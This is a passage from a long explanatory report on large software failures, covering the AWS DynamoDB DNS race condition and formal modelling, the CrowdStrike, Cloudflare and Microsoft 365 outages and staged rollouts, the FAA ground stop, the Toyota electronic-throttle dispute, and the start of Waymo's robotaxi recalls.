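Newcombe and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm that the finished code matched the verified design, and that they knew of no practical way to predict overloads in which slow responses cause retries and retries cause more delay. The 2025 lease failure was a similar kind of overload, so a typical TLA+ model would probably not have predicted it. Brooker and Desai report that AWS now also uses simulations to study such behaviour, but describe the tools as still at an early stage.

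### The DNS automation had no model

By 2023 AWS had more than 100 TLA+ models, according to an AWS presentation (2023). None of them covered the DNS automation. Howard said the team had models for many other parts of DynamoDB but built one for this system only after the outage, to check the repair.

The new model showed that the original design was correct. Over the years, the code had come to differ from the design in small details, and those differences created the race condition. Howard therefore doubted that a model made at the start would have helped, and Surfing Complexity agrees that it would not have caught the defect.

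This is true of a model that engineers write once and then put away. Newcombe and colleagues recommended keeping the model and using it to test later changes. DynamoDB's designer did so when he added a way to move data between data centres, and the checker found a defect in his first attempt. But the engineers who changed the DNS code may not have thought such small details needed a new check. Brooker and Desai describe PObserve, a 2023 tool that compares a running system's logs with its model. It might have revealed the drift earlier if the differences appeared in the logs before they did any harm.

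A model also has to be detailed enough to show the race. Demirbas built a small model of the DNS system from public accounts, with help from ChatGPT. His first version treated everything an enactor does with a plan as a single step, so no race could appear. When he split that step into receiving the plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found a sequence of events that deleted the plan in use.

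Amazon's engineers had the right tool for the race condition and years of experience with it, but they had not built a model. They needed to keep checking the code as it changed, which is more work than modelling the design once before launch and has no natural end. Modelling only before launch, the step most teams would think of, would have given them a correct result and perhaps false confidence.

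### Repairs and redesign

AWS switched off the DNS automation in every region on 20 October, because the same race condition could have occurred in any of them. This did little harm, since the DynamoDB team adds capacity long before needing it. The team had a fix by 22 October, installed it in one region on 24 October and had it running worldwide by 28 October.

Ordinary tests rarely expose a race condition, so the team checked the fix with the new model and had Amazon Q, an AI assistant, compare the model with the code. The assistant found the differences that had caused the race, but it also reported some that were deliberate simplifications in the model. When it analysed the logs, it picked out a failure that was a result of the outage and not its cause, so engineers still had to judge each finding.

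AWS also promised to change the systems that had prolonged the outage. It planned to test recovery from mass lease failures, to slow incoming work when queues grow long, and to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Separate zones did not protect customers from the DNS failure because they all shared one address. Zones work better against physical faults. When a data centre in the same region overheated in May 2026, the damage stayed within one of six zones, although the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost core functions for more than five hours, according to ITPro. The DynamoDB team is now dividing the database into "cells", each with its own address and DNS automation, so that a similar error would affect only some customers. Customers have to update their software before AWS can finish the change.

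The team is also considering whether to produce fewer plans. Most plans made routine changes that could have waited for hours, and Howard said the race would never have come to light if the planner had written fewer. AWS could send routine changes through a slow, careful process and keep a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would then rarely use the fast process, and might not discover it was broken until they needed it.

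## Software updates that stopped computers worldwide (2024 to 2026)

Amazon released its repaired DNS automation in one region before the others. This is a staged rollout, which means releasing a change to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. It can catch some faults that testing misses, because the first machines run the change with real users and traffic, which a laboratory cannot fully reproduce.

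Staged rollouts can prevent some large outages, but not all. CrowdStrike in July 2024 and Cloudflare in November 2025 each sent a faulty data file to all their machines at once, and a staged rollout would very probably have stopped both files. Microsoft used a staged rollout, over several weeks, for a change to its email system in July 2026, but more than three months later that change cut customers off from their email for almost 24 hours.

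### CrowdStrike's missing input

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see what every other program is doing. If an ordinary program tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes that program, but the same error in kernel software crashes the whole computer.

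Attackers change their methods faster than CrowdStrike can release new versions of Falcon, so the company also sends data files containing patterns to look for. Falcon's interpreter compares these patterns with activity on the computer. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern, for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20.

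The mismatch did no harm for about five months because every pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter had no need to look at the input. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value there:

```
inputs supplied:                1, 2, 3, ... 20
field 21 holds a wildcard:      accept anything, read nothing
field 21 requires a value:      read input 21, which does not exist
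```

The interpreter read past the end of its list of inputs, and the computer crashed.

Several of CrowdStrike's checks could have revealed the mismatch. Its developers ran 12 automated test cases, but all of them used a wildcard in field 21. The new type also passed a stress test that used a pattern written to match any value. Before release, a separate program called the validator checked each new file, but against the definition that wrongly listed 21 inputs. Ariane 5's engineers similarly tested their guidance unit against requirements that left out the rocket's trajectory.

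Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike soon replaced it, but many computers crashed again after each restart, before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a workaround for these computers. Someone usually had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. By 29 July about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

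A staged rollout would have caught this defect. Machines crashed the next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind, so the first few hundred to receive the file would have started failing almost immediately. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to progressively larger groups of machines, waiting after each group, and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also added a check that stops the interpreter from reading past the end of the list, which would have prevented the crash even if the file had gone to every machine at once.

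### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and blocking attacks. One of its services uses a machine-learning classifier to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot (an automated program). The classifier needs a file that lists the features, or traits of a request, it uses to make this estimate. Cloudflare produced a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network because bot operators change their tactics quickly.

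On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces this file. The program that built the file looked up the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, it had access to only one set of columns. Afterwards it also had access to the underlying copies, so the file listed features more than once.

The traffic software set aside memory for at most 200 features, and Cloudflare normally used about 60. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size and contained more than 200 features, although doubling 60 gives only 120. The newer version of the software had no instructions for handling a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real people.

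Cloudflare could have carried this traffic without bot scores. As in Ariane 5's guidance unit, an error in a secondary calculation stopped a function that everything else needed.

The engineers were changing the database one part at a time. Every five minutes, the file came from either a changed part, which made the network fail, or an unchanged one, which let it recover. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to fail too. They restored an earlier file at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after customers saw the first errors. Changing the database gradually had made the cause harder to find and had not limited the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network.

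### Why configuration skipped the stages

Cloudflare already released software in stages. Its *Code Orange* (2025) describes how a new version goes first to its employees, then to customers on the free plan, and then to a growing share of other customers. If something looks wrong at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version.

Cloudflare delivered configuration, the settings and data that change how software behaves, through a different system called Quicksilver, which reached 90 percent of its servers within seconds. This speed helps a customer who is under attack and has just written a rule to block the attacker, and Cloudflare's own teams used the same system. CrowdStrike also distinguished configuration from code, and described its pattern files as configuration data. But this distinction does not protect the program that reads the file, because new data can make the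 program run a branch of its code that it has never run before.

Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, before it had changed this process. Its engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They changed a security tool everywhere at once, and 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network failed for about 25 minutes.

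Cloudflare then decided to release configuration changes in the same stages as software. The team behind each service has to define in advance what counts as a failure, how fast a change may spread and how to undo it. A file that changes every five minutes leaves little time for a staged release, but the trial can be short. In November an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, so a few minutes on a small group of machines might have been enough to catch it. The company concluded that near-instant release is rarely necessary.

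Cloudflare also planned protection against problems that staged rollouts miss. If a file is bad, the software should fall back on safe default values, and if the classifier fails, traffic should still pass. Cloudflare will check the files it produces as strictly as files from outsiders. It is changing its emergency access rules because its security systems blocked engineers from some of the tools they needed during both outages.

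### Microsoft's fix that worked for three months

Microsoft 365 includes Exchange Online for email, Teams for chat and meetings, and Office. Users reach these services through gateways, which are servers that accept incoming connections and pass them on. In July 2026 Microsoft changed the Windows software on its gateways to fix an earlier problem. According to its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, Microsoft rolled out the change worldwide over several weeks, and it then ran for more than three months without trouble.

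The change had introduced lock contention, in which processes get stuck waiting for one resource. If too many need the same lock, the queue can grow faster than it clears. The danger depends partly on how many cores a server has, because each core can work on one request at a time, so with more cores, more requests can compete for the lock.

Suppose that each request needs 10 milliseconds of a core's time and has to hold the lock for 1 of them. The lock then allows at most 1,000 requests a second, however many cores the server has:

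| Server | Limit set by the cores | Limit set by the lock | Requests per second it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cores | 800 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 32 cores | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On the small server, the cores reach their limit first, so a load test would not show that the lock was a problem. Engineers might then expect the large server to handle four times as much, but its queue would start to grow at less than a third of that load. The waiting requests also take up memory and, in practice, can take up processor time.

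Microsoft's load tests had this weakness. Charles Lamanna, the executive who published a summary of the causes, said in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores. They also used different traffic. The rollout must have included the many-core servers, since the change reached the whole world, but those servers had not yet received the load that would make the queue grow uncontrollably.

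### How the load spread

That load came on 12 November. Microsoft runs two gateway systems so that a service can switch to the other if one fails. At 01:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused Teams to switch to the gateway that also served Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Isolated servers failed in some regions over the following hours, but the main outage started at 16:20 UTC, when North American traffic was near its daily peak.

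Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was also offline. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue from the previous day, but the final report, Microsoft (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance. Each remaining server therefore had to carry about 16 percent more load (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). Microsoft considered the combination of maintenance, extra Teams traffic and peak demand to be within normal limits, and it would have been if the July change had not lowered the limit.

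When a gateway server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic system sent its users to the remaining servers, bringing them closer to stalling too. Within two hours, more than 80 percent of the North American servers were unresponsive. The remaining fifth would have needed to carry about five times their usual load to keep everyone connected. Power lines in Ohio had failed in much the same way in 2003.

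Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units, partly to keep a failure in one from spreading. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, these barriers failed because of "a separate issue" that Lamanna did not describe. Barriers between servers also give little protection if the system can move load across them. The final report explains that once capacity in North America ran out, the traffic system sent users to other regions, and the overload spread with them.

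### Repairing an old change

Microsoft's engineers took three hours to realise that the problem was the number of missing servers, not a rise in traffic. They took another five hours to find that competing processes were blocking connections. Amanda Silver, a Microsoft vice president, wrote in a memo that the engineers had exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and struggled to keep track of one another's theories, according to Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*.

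When a change causes trouble during its rollout, engineers know what to suspect and can usually switch it off, but the July change was too old for that. Lamanna said that Microsoft's normal tools could not quickly reverse it, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), engineers then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to service.

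Some servers stalled again as soon as they returned, because so many users were waiting to connect. Amazon's engineers had faced the same difficulty a year earlier. To speed up the repair, Microsoft gave up much of the caution of a staged rollout and updated large blocks of servers together, in some cases more than half a region. Teams and the Office programs had recovered earlier by switching to the other gateway, which Exchange Online could not do.

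According to Silver's memo, Lamanna later told colleagues that the gateway component had been through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". If so, Microsoft had evidence long before July that the component was weak, but each failure was presumably too small to prompt a redesign.

Microsoft plans to load-test its newest many-core servers with more realistic traffic, according to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026). It wants Teams to switch gateways only within the affected region by the end of 2026, and different services to have separate pools of gateway capacity by March 2027. Better load tests might have found the July defect, while regional switching and separate pools should also limit the damage from undiscovered defects.

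### What staging catches and what it misses

A staged rollout works best when a defect appears soon, on almost any machine, and automatic monitoring can detect it. The defects in the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare files met all these conditions. Detecting a rarer defect takes more machines or more time. Suppose a defect crashes one machine in 10,000 each day, at random. In a trial on 1,000 machines, the chance of at least one crash is about 10 percent in one day and about 63 percent in ten days.

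Waiting longer between stages of an update helps much less when machines are safe up to a certain load and fail together above it. Microsoft's change ran on all the gateway servers for three months, longer than any company would normally wait between stages, and the load never reached the dangerous level in that time.

Cascading failures also don't show up early in a rollout. While 5 percent of servers run the new version, the other 95 percent can take over all the work of those servers with only about 5 percent more load each. The failure can spread from server to server only when most of them run the new version, and by then the rollout is nearly over. To learn what happens at full scale, engineers have to overload a realistic copy of the system or remove servers from the real one.

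The software that manages a staged rollout can also contain defects. In September 2020 Microsoft prepared an update to its sign-in service. The update was meant for a test group with no customer data, but a defect in the rollout system sent it to every group at once. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that the automatic rollback then failed because the rollout system's data were corrupt. Engineers had to bypass the system and restore the service by hand.

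The US air traffic ground stop of 13 November 2026 happened even though equipment was being installed one site at a time, which is also a kind of staged rollout. The contractor L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre in the FAA's network. Officials said that the same type of Juniper device had been installed at least 68 times without problems, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*. But an installation at a site in Arkansas set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted 17 of the 22 regional control centres. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the Juniper device, says that the device is not a router and worked exactly as configured (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The company's chief executive added that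 the device had an unneeded multicasting feature enabled, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress that there had been a bad installation, a bad configuration and a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. The dispute remains open, and on 2 December the transportation secretary asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network (Travel Noire, 2026).

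### Pressure to patch faster

Releasing an update in stages can give attackers time to exploit a vulnerability before every customer receives the patch that closes it. Anyone who obtains the patch in the first stage can find the weakness by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Google warned in November 2026 that attackers now use AI systems to do this and to build an attack without human involvement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'It's not fine'*.

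Microsoft faces this pressure. Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, wrote in a memo that an urgent fix had recently taken five to six days to reach all its servers. He wants fixes for the most urgent security problems to be released safely worldwide within an hour of detection. An hour is long enough to catch a faulty file like CrowdStrike's, but too short to see how a change behaves as traffic rises and falls over a day, let alone to encounter the conditions that exposed the July defect.

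Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks that pressure to install patches quickly contributed to the outages of November 2026. Within about a week of Microsoft's failure and the ground stop, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. Warner argued that AI finds vulnerabilities so quickly, and in so many systems, that organisations have to install many patches at once, faster than their systems can handle. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected that multiple patches had caused the NSA's trouble.

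Microsoft's explanation gives this theory little support. The company said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused its outage (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*). That does not fully answer Warner, who blamed hurried repairs rather than the actions of AI systems. The timetable is stronger evidence against the theory, because Microsoft spread the fix over several weeks. The ground stop began with a planned replacement of old lines, and officials said that the FAA's new AI tool played no part. The other organisations' explanations were too brief to show whether hurried repairs were to blame. The NSA mentioned scheduled maintenance, JPMorgan Chase an internal software bug and Apple an internal update.

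Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 is stronger evidence that haste can have the effect Warner describes. Engineers were rushing to protect customers from a known vulnerability, and the change they made caused the outage. The risk is the same whether a person or an AI system finds the vulnerability, but finding vulnerabilities faster would lead to more rushed fixes.

It is less clear that outages have become more common. Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said his team had compared the week of the Microsoft outage with the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase, according to MeriTalk (2026). His finding weakens some commentators' claim at the time that so many failures in one week could not be a coincidence. But it is a poor test of Warner's argument, because if pressure to patch had been causing outages all year, the 52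 weeks used for comparison would include them. A simple count also gives a brief local fault as much weight as a day without email for millions of people. A better test would go back several years and separate the outages that began with a security patch from the rest.

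## The dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle

Investigators eventually agreed on what the software had done in most of the failures described so far, but two teams of experts who examined the 2005 Toyota Camry's throttle software disagreed. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no software defect that would by itself make the car accelerate. Michael Barr, a software engineer, told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that such defects existed and had probably caused a fatal crash.

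US drivers filed 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration between 2000 and 2010, 3,054 of them about Toyotas, according to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, had asked NASA to find out whether Toyota's electronics could be the cause.

### How an electronic throttle works

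The throttle is a valve that limits how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power the engine produces. In older cars, a mechanical linkage joins it to the accelerator pedal. Toyota replaced the linkage with electronics in the 2002 Camry. Two sensors measure the position of the pedal, the engine computer calculates how far the valve should open, and a small motor moves it. Other sensors measure the valve's actual position, and a second chip checks the main processor.

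The designers included safeguards in case some of these parts failed. If one pedal sensor fails, the computer enters a "limp home" mode, which limits the valve opening to about 18 degrees. If either sensor indicates that the driver has released the pedal, the computer cuts off fuel to keep the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute.

### What NASA examined

NASA's *Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to the study, describes how its software team examined more than 280,000 lines of code, mainly from the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, from mid-April to mid-August 2010. The team began with static analysis, in which a program searches code for likely mistakes without running it. One tool gave 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, or 0.74 counting comments and blank lines. NASA regards about one or fewer as a sign of a well-managed project. Another tool gave 962 warnings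 of possible buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The team found nothing among the warnings that would make the car accelerate.

The engineers also used a model checker, the same kind of tool as Amazon's TLA+ checker. It found possible timing problems between simultaneous tasks, but these would occur only with delays that NASA considered unrealistic. Even assuming such delays, the team could not connect any of the problems to unintended acceleration.

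Engineers took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. The engineers raised the engine speed by feeding a strong signal directly into the pedal's wires, but they first had to separate two wires from the rest of the bundle.

### Faults in the pedal sensors

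NASA found a fault in a pedal from another car that had drawn a complaint. A tin whisker, a tiny metal crystal that can grow on tin-plated parts, had connected the outputs of the pedal's two sensors. If the driver pushed the pedal slowly, the car responded jerkily and could reach full throttle. In some conditions the computer recorded no trouble code. But releasing the pedal always closed the throttle, so this fault could not explain a car that accelerated with nobody touching the pedal.

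In theory, two faults together could open the throttle without leaving a trouble code, by changing both pedal sensor signals so that they looked like a normal press of the pedal. This would require electrical resistances within a narrow range, and most similar faults would miss that range and leave a code. If such faults were common, Toyota's warranty records should have contained many of these codes, but NASA found no sign of this.

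### The limits NASA stated

NASA concluded that Toyota's electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported. Michael Kirsch, one of the study's leaders, said in a U.S. Department of Transportation announcement that NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. But the report also states that the lack of proof against the system "does not vindicate" it, and that no reasonable amount of testing could show such software to be free of errors.

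The study had practical limits too. NASA had no car that repeatedly accelerated by itself, and its engineers could not observe what was happening inside the engine computer. Some of the code was recursive, meaning that routines called themselves directly or through other routines, and the team did not analyse all of it. The team only began building a version of the whole program for automated testing in mid-July, and did not finish checking that version.

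Toyota had reported 35 million miles of system-level testing, but drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once in 1.4 billion miles. Even if software caused every reported case, that testing would have had only about a 2.5 percent chance of producing one, although unreported cases would raise that figure.

### Barr's explanation

In 2007 Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped down an off-ramp and crashed. The crash seriously injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and Barr testified for them. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013) reports that he blamed a software malfunction and ruled out that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

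Barr's team had access to the source code over about 18 months and built on NASA's review. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides he showed the jury, explains that the software divides its work among 24 tasks. The one he calls Task X calculates a throttle command from the position of the pedal, and another task reads the command and drives the motor:

```
normal:        pedal -> Task X -> throttle command -> motor task -> valve
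Task X dead:   pedal              last command     -> motor task -> valve
```

The operating system keeps a record in memory of which tasks to run. If a single bit in that record changes, a task can stop running, which Barr calls task death. If Task X stops, the throttle stays where the last command put it, and the accelerator pedal has no effect. If something also corrupts the command, the throttle can move to a new position.

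Toyota's software stored a second copy of many important values so that it could detect when either copy changed. Barr found no second copy of the throttle command or of the operating system's record. He also said that the main processor's memory had no hardware error correction and that NASA had wrongly believed it did. NASA's report does list error correction among the protections, so the two teams relied partly on different descriptions of the same computer.

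Toyota and Barr also had different figures for the stack, the memory that holds temporary data for routines in progress. If the stack outgrows its space, it overwrites the memory next to it, which in this computer held the operating system's data. Toyota had set aside 4,096 bytes and told NASA the software needed at most 1,688, or 41 percent. Barr calculated 94 percent, which leaves only about 250 bytes, and his figure did not include recursion. He said Toyota had left out about 350 functions and the space the operating system needs when it switches between tasks.

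The teams disagreed less about the quality of the code. NASA counted more than 11,500 global variables, values that any task can change. Toyota said it had checked by hand that tasks could not interfere with one another through these variables. NASA estimated that such a check could take 17 to 34 weeks. It rechecked a small random sample and found no errors.

NASA also found more than 7,000 breaches of 35 rules from MISRA C, a set of programming guidelines for the car industry. Barr checked the code against the full set and found more than 80,000. Most of the breaches NASA counted involved macros, a kind of shorthand in code, and many were probably harmless. The counts suggest that the code was hard to check, but they cannot show that it made a car accelerate. Toyota wrote this software before the ISO 26262 standard existed.

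### Why the safeguards could miss a dead task

According to Barr, Task X also ran all five modes meant to protect the driver from a throttle fault. If this one task stopped running, the car could therefore lose both throttle control and that protection, which is a common-cause failure.

The computer also had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. Barr found that a clock-driven routine reset the timer and could keep running after other tasks had stopped. The restarted server in FirstEnergy's control room had a similar weakness, because its checks confirmed that the alarm program was running but not that it was producing alarms.

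Engineers stopped tasks in real cars to see what would happen. Barr's results combine these tests, some of them by Toyota's own expert, with a study of the code:

| Result when one task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| No safeguard detected it in at least one test | 15 |
| The watchdog restarted the computer | 1 |
| The engine stalled without any action by the driver | 4 |
| A safeguard acted only after the driver moved a pedal | 4 |

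Task X is in the last group. If the driver pressed or released the brake after the task died, the second chip detected a mismatch, cut the engine's power and then stalled it. But if the driver was already pressing the brake, even lightly, when the task died, the chip did nothing until the driver fully released it. Toyota's expert called this check a designed fail-safe. Barr objected that a driver in an emergency is unlikely to release the brake.

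### What the tests showed and what Barr inferred

The tests showed that the throttle could stay open if Task X stopped running. In one test, a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour went past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds. The findings that the code lacked second copies and broke coding rules also do not depend on what happened in any particular crash.

Barr inferred the rest of the explanation, including that a memory fault had stopped Task X in Bookout's car. He acknowledged in his slides that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty. He relied partly on ruling out other causes. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, inspectors found no mechanical fault, and Schwarz had described an alert driver using the brakes. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped in a shorter distance with the throttle closed.

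If Task X had died before Bookout braked, the brake check should have cut the engine's power when she pressed the pedal. Barr's explanation therefore works best if she was already braking when the task died, which is plausible on an off-ramp. But drivers normally release the accelerator before braking, so the last throttle command would have been close to idle. For the car to speed up, the memory fault would probably also have had to change that command. Barr argued that one corruption event could both kill the task and change the command, but his slides don't include an estimate of how likely that is.

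Barr wrote that his team had found the malfunction NASA was looking for (article reposted by Benjaminson, 2014). That fairly describes the gap in the safeguards, which NASA had missed. But his team demonstrated what happens after Task X dies, and the jury also had to decide whether the task had died in Bookout's car.

*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that the jury found against Toyota on 24 October 2013. Toyota then settled for an undisclosed sum before the jury could decide on punitive damages. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, jurors stayed to discuss the trial, and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers said they had been ready to punish the company. A civil jury needs to find only that a cause is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than GE's engineers met in 2003 when they reproduced the alarm failure in a laboratory.

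A federal court handling other claims against Toyota treated the design and the cause of a crash as separate questions. It excluded testimony about a "full-throttle bug" that experts could have tested but had not, and several opinions about ultimate causes, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp*. It still let a jury consider whether the design was defective.

### Floor mats, sticking pedals and the wrong pedal

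NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) identified two mechanical causes of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. A floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, or the pedal could stick when partly pressed. Toyota had recalled more than seven million vehicles for these problems. NHTSA believed that trapped pedals best explained the few long, high-speed incidents, which were the most dangerous.

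In most complaints, however, the car was standing still or moving slowly when the engine suddenly raced, and many drivers said the brakes had not worked. NHTSA thought that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The best evidence came from event data recorders, which store information from around the time of a crash. In the cars NHTSA inspected in 2010, the recorders indicated that drivers had pressed the accelerator and had not braked, or had braked only in the last second or so. The one exception involved a trapped pedal.

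This explanation also fits the pattern of complaints, which rose with publicity but did not rise consistently across Toyota's models when they received electronic throttles. It fits the brake tests too, since the test cars' brakes could overcome a fully open throttle. However, pumping the brakes could weaken them by using up the vacuum that helps the driver press the pedal.

These explanations account for many complaints, but they do not settle Bookout's case. Koopman (2014), who also testified for the plaintiffs, points out that neither recall covered her car's model year. Toyota's lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. The recorder in a 2005 Camry stored no data from before a crash, so it could not show whether this had happened.

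### What Toyota admitted in 2014

In a later criminal settlement, Toyota admitted that it had misled US consumers about two safety problems, each of which caused a type of unintended acceleration (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014). It did not admit that its software was defective, although people sometimes misread the settlement that way. The company accepted one charge of wire fraud and agreed to pay $1.2 billion. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, and Toyota accepted an independent monitor to review, among other things, whether its public safety statements were true.

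The two problems were trapped and sticking pedals. Toyota had cancelled a planned US fix for the sticking pedals and told employees and a supplier not to write anything down about the design changes, according to IndustryWeek's *Toyota Pays $1.2 Billion for 'Sticky Pedal' Cover-Up*. Both problems are mechanical, so the admission doesn't show whether the throttle software was faulty. Toyota's concealment is a good reason to distrust its assurances on other subjects, but it is not evidence that Task X can stop running during ordinary driving.

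### Evidence that disappears at restart

The main difficulty is that a memory fault may leave nothing for an inspector to find. Restarting the engine computer clears its working memory and restarts every task. NASA noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could recover the software's state from before an incident. The computer did not record its restarts, which took about a tenth of a second and which a driver would not notice.

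If an inspector finds no fault in a crashed car, that does not help determine whether Task X stopped running or the driver pressed the wrong pedal, because one would expect the same result in either case. Finding a plausible defect in the code does not settle the matter either, because the defect may stay latent in nearly all the cars that share it.

Outsiders cannot easily check either team's work, because Toyota's source code and Barr's 800-page report are confidential. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions. Some later commentary nevertheless treats the question as settled. For example, *Not To Pick On Toyota* (2019), which recommends a talk by Koopman, attributes deaths from sudden acceleration to failures in software development.

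Carmakers can reduce the danger without resolving the dispute. Barr proposed that the second chip restart the main computer if the driver is braking and the throttle does not close. He said that the chip already had the inputs and memory it needed, so the change would have added nothing to the cost of each car. NASA saw a broad benefit in letting the brake override the accelerator, since this protects against mechanical as well as electronic faults. An override would not help a driver who presses only the accelerator, mistaking it for the brake. It would also need to work without Task X, or it could fail along with the throttle control.

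## Waymo's robotaxi recalls (2025 and 2026)

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten US cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed at least five recalls of its driving software. One was about cars that passed stopped school buses, one was about flooded roads, two were about closed freeway lanes, and one was about police officers directing traffic by hand.

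Programmers wrote the rules in Toyota's throttle software, so both teams of experts could at least read them. Much of a Waymo car's driving depends on learned components, which is software that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. This makes it harder to work out why a car made a mistake and to confirm that an update has fixed the problem.

### From sensor data to driving

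A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software uses their readings and a detailed map to work out what is around the car and predict what each vehicle and person will do next. It then chooses a path and a speed, and repeats the process many times a second.

Neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, do much of this work. During training, a computer runs the network on recorded examples and gradually changes the values until the outputs are close to the right ones. Engineers don't write down what a cyclist looks like, and they won't find a line in the finished network that defines one. Engineers do write ordinary rules around the learned parts, but Waymo does not identify in its recall filings which parts are learned and which are written rules.

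A car can also request information or advice from a remote assistant, a person working in an office that may be in another state.

### Recalls by software update

US carmakers must file a recall when they decide their vehicles have a safety defect. Owners then usually take their cars to a garage. Waymo owns all its affected cars and updates them remotely, so it has no other owners to notify and can install the fix before it files the recall. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars over software older than a November 2024 release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

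A recall of such a fleet is mainly a public record of what went wrong and what the company changed. Waymo supports further talks on how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

### Stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it. The car crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, then continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in which it judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

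The school district in Austin, Texas, soon supplied evidence of this. It has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and by 20 November it had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

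NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

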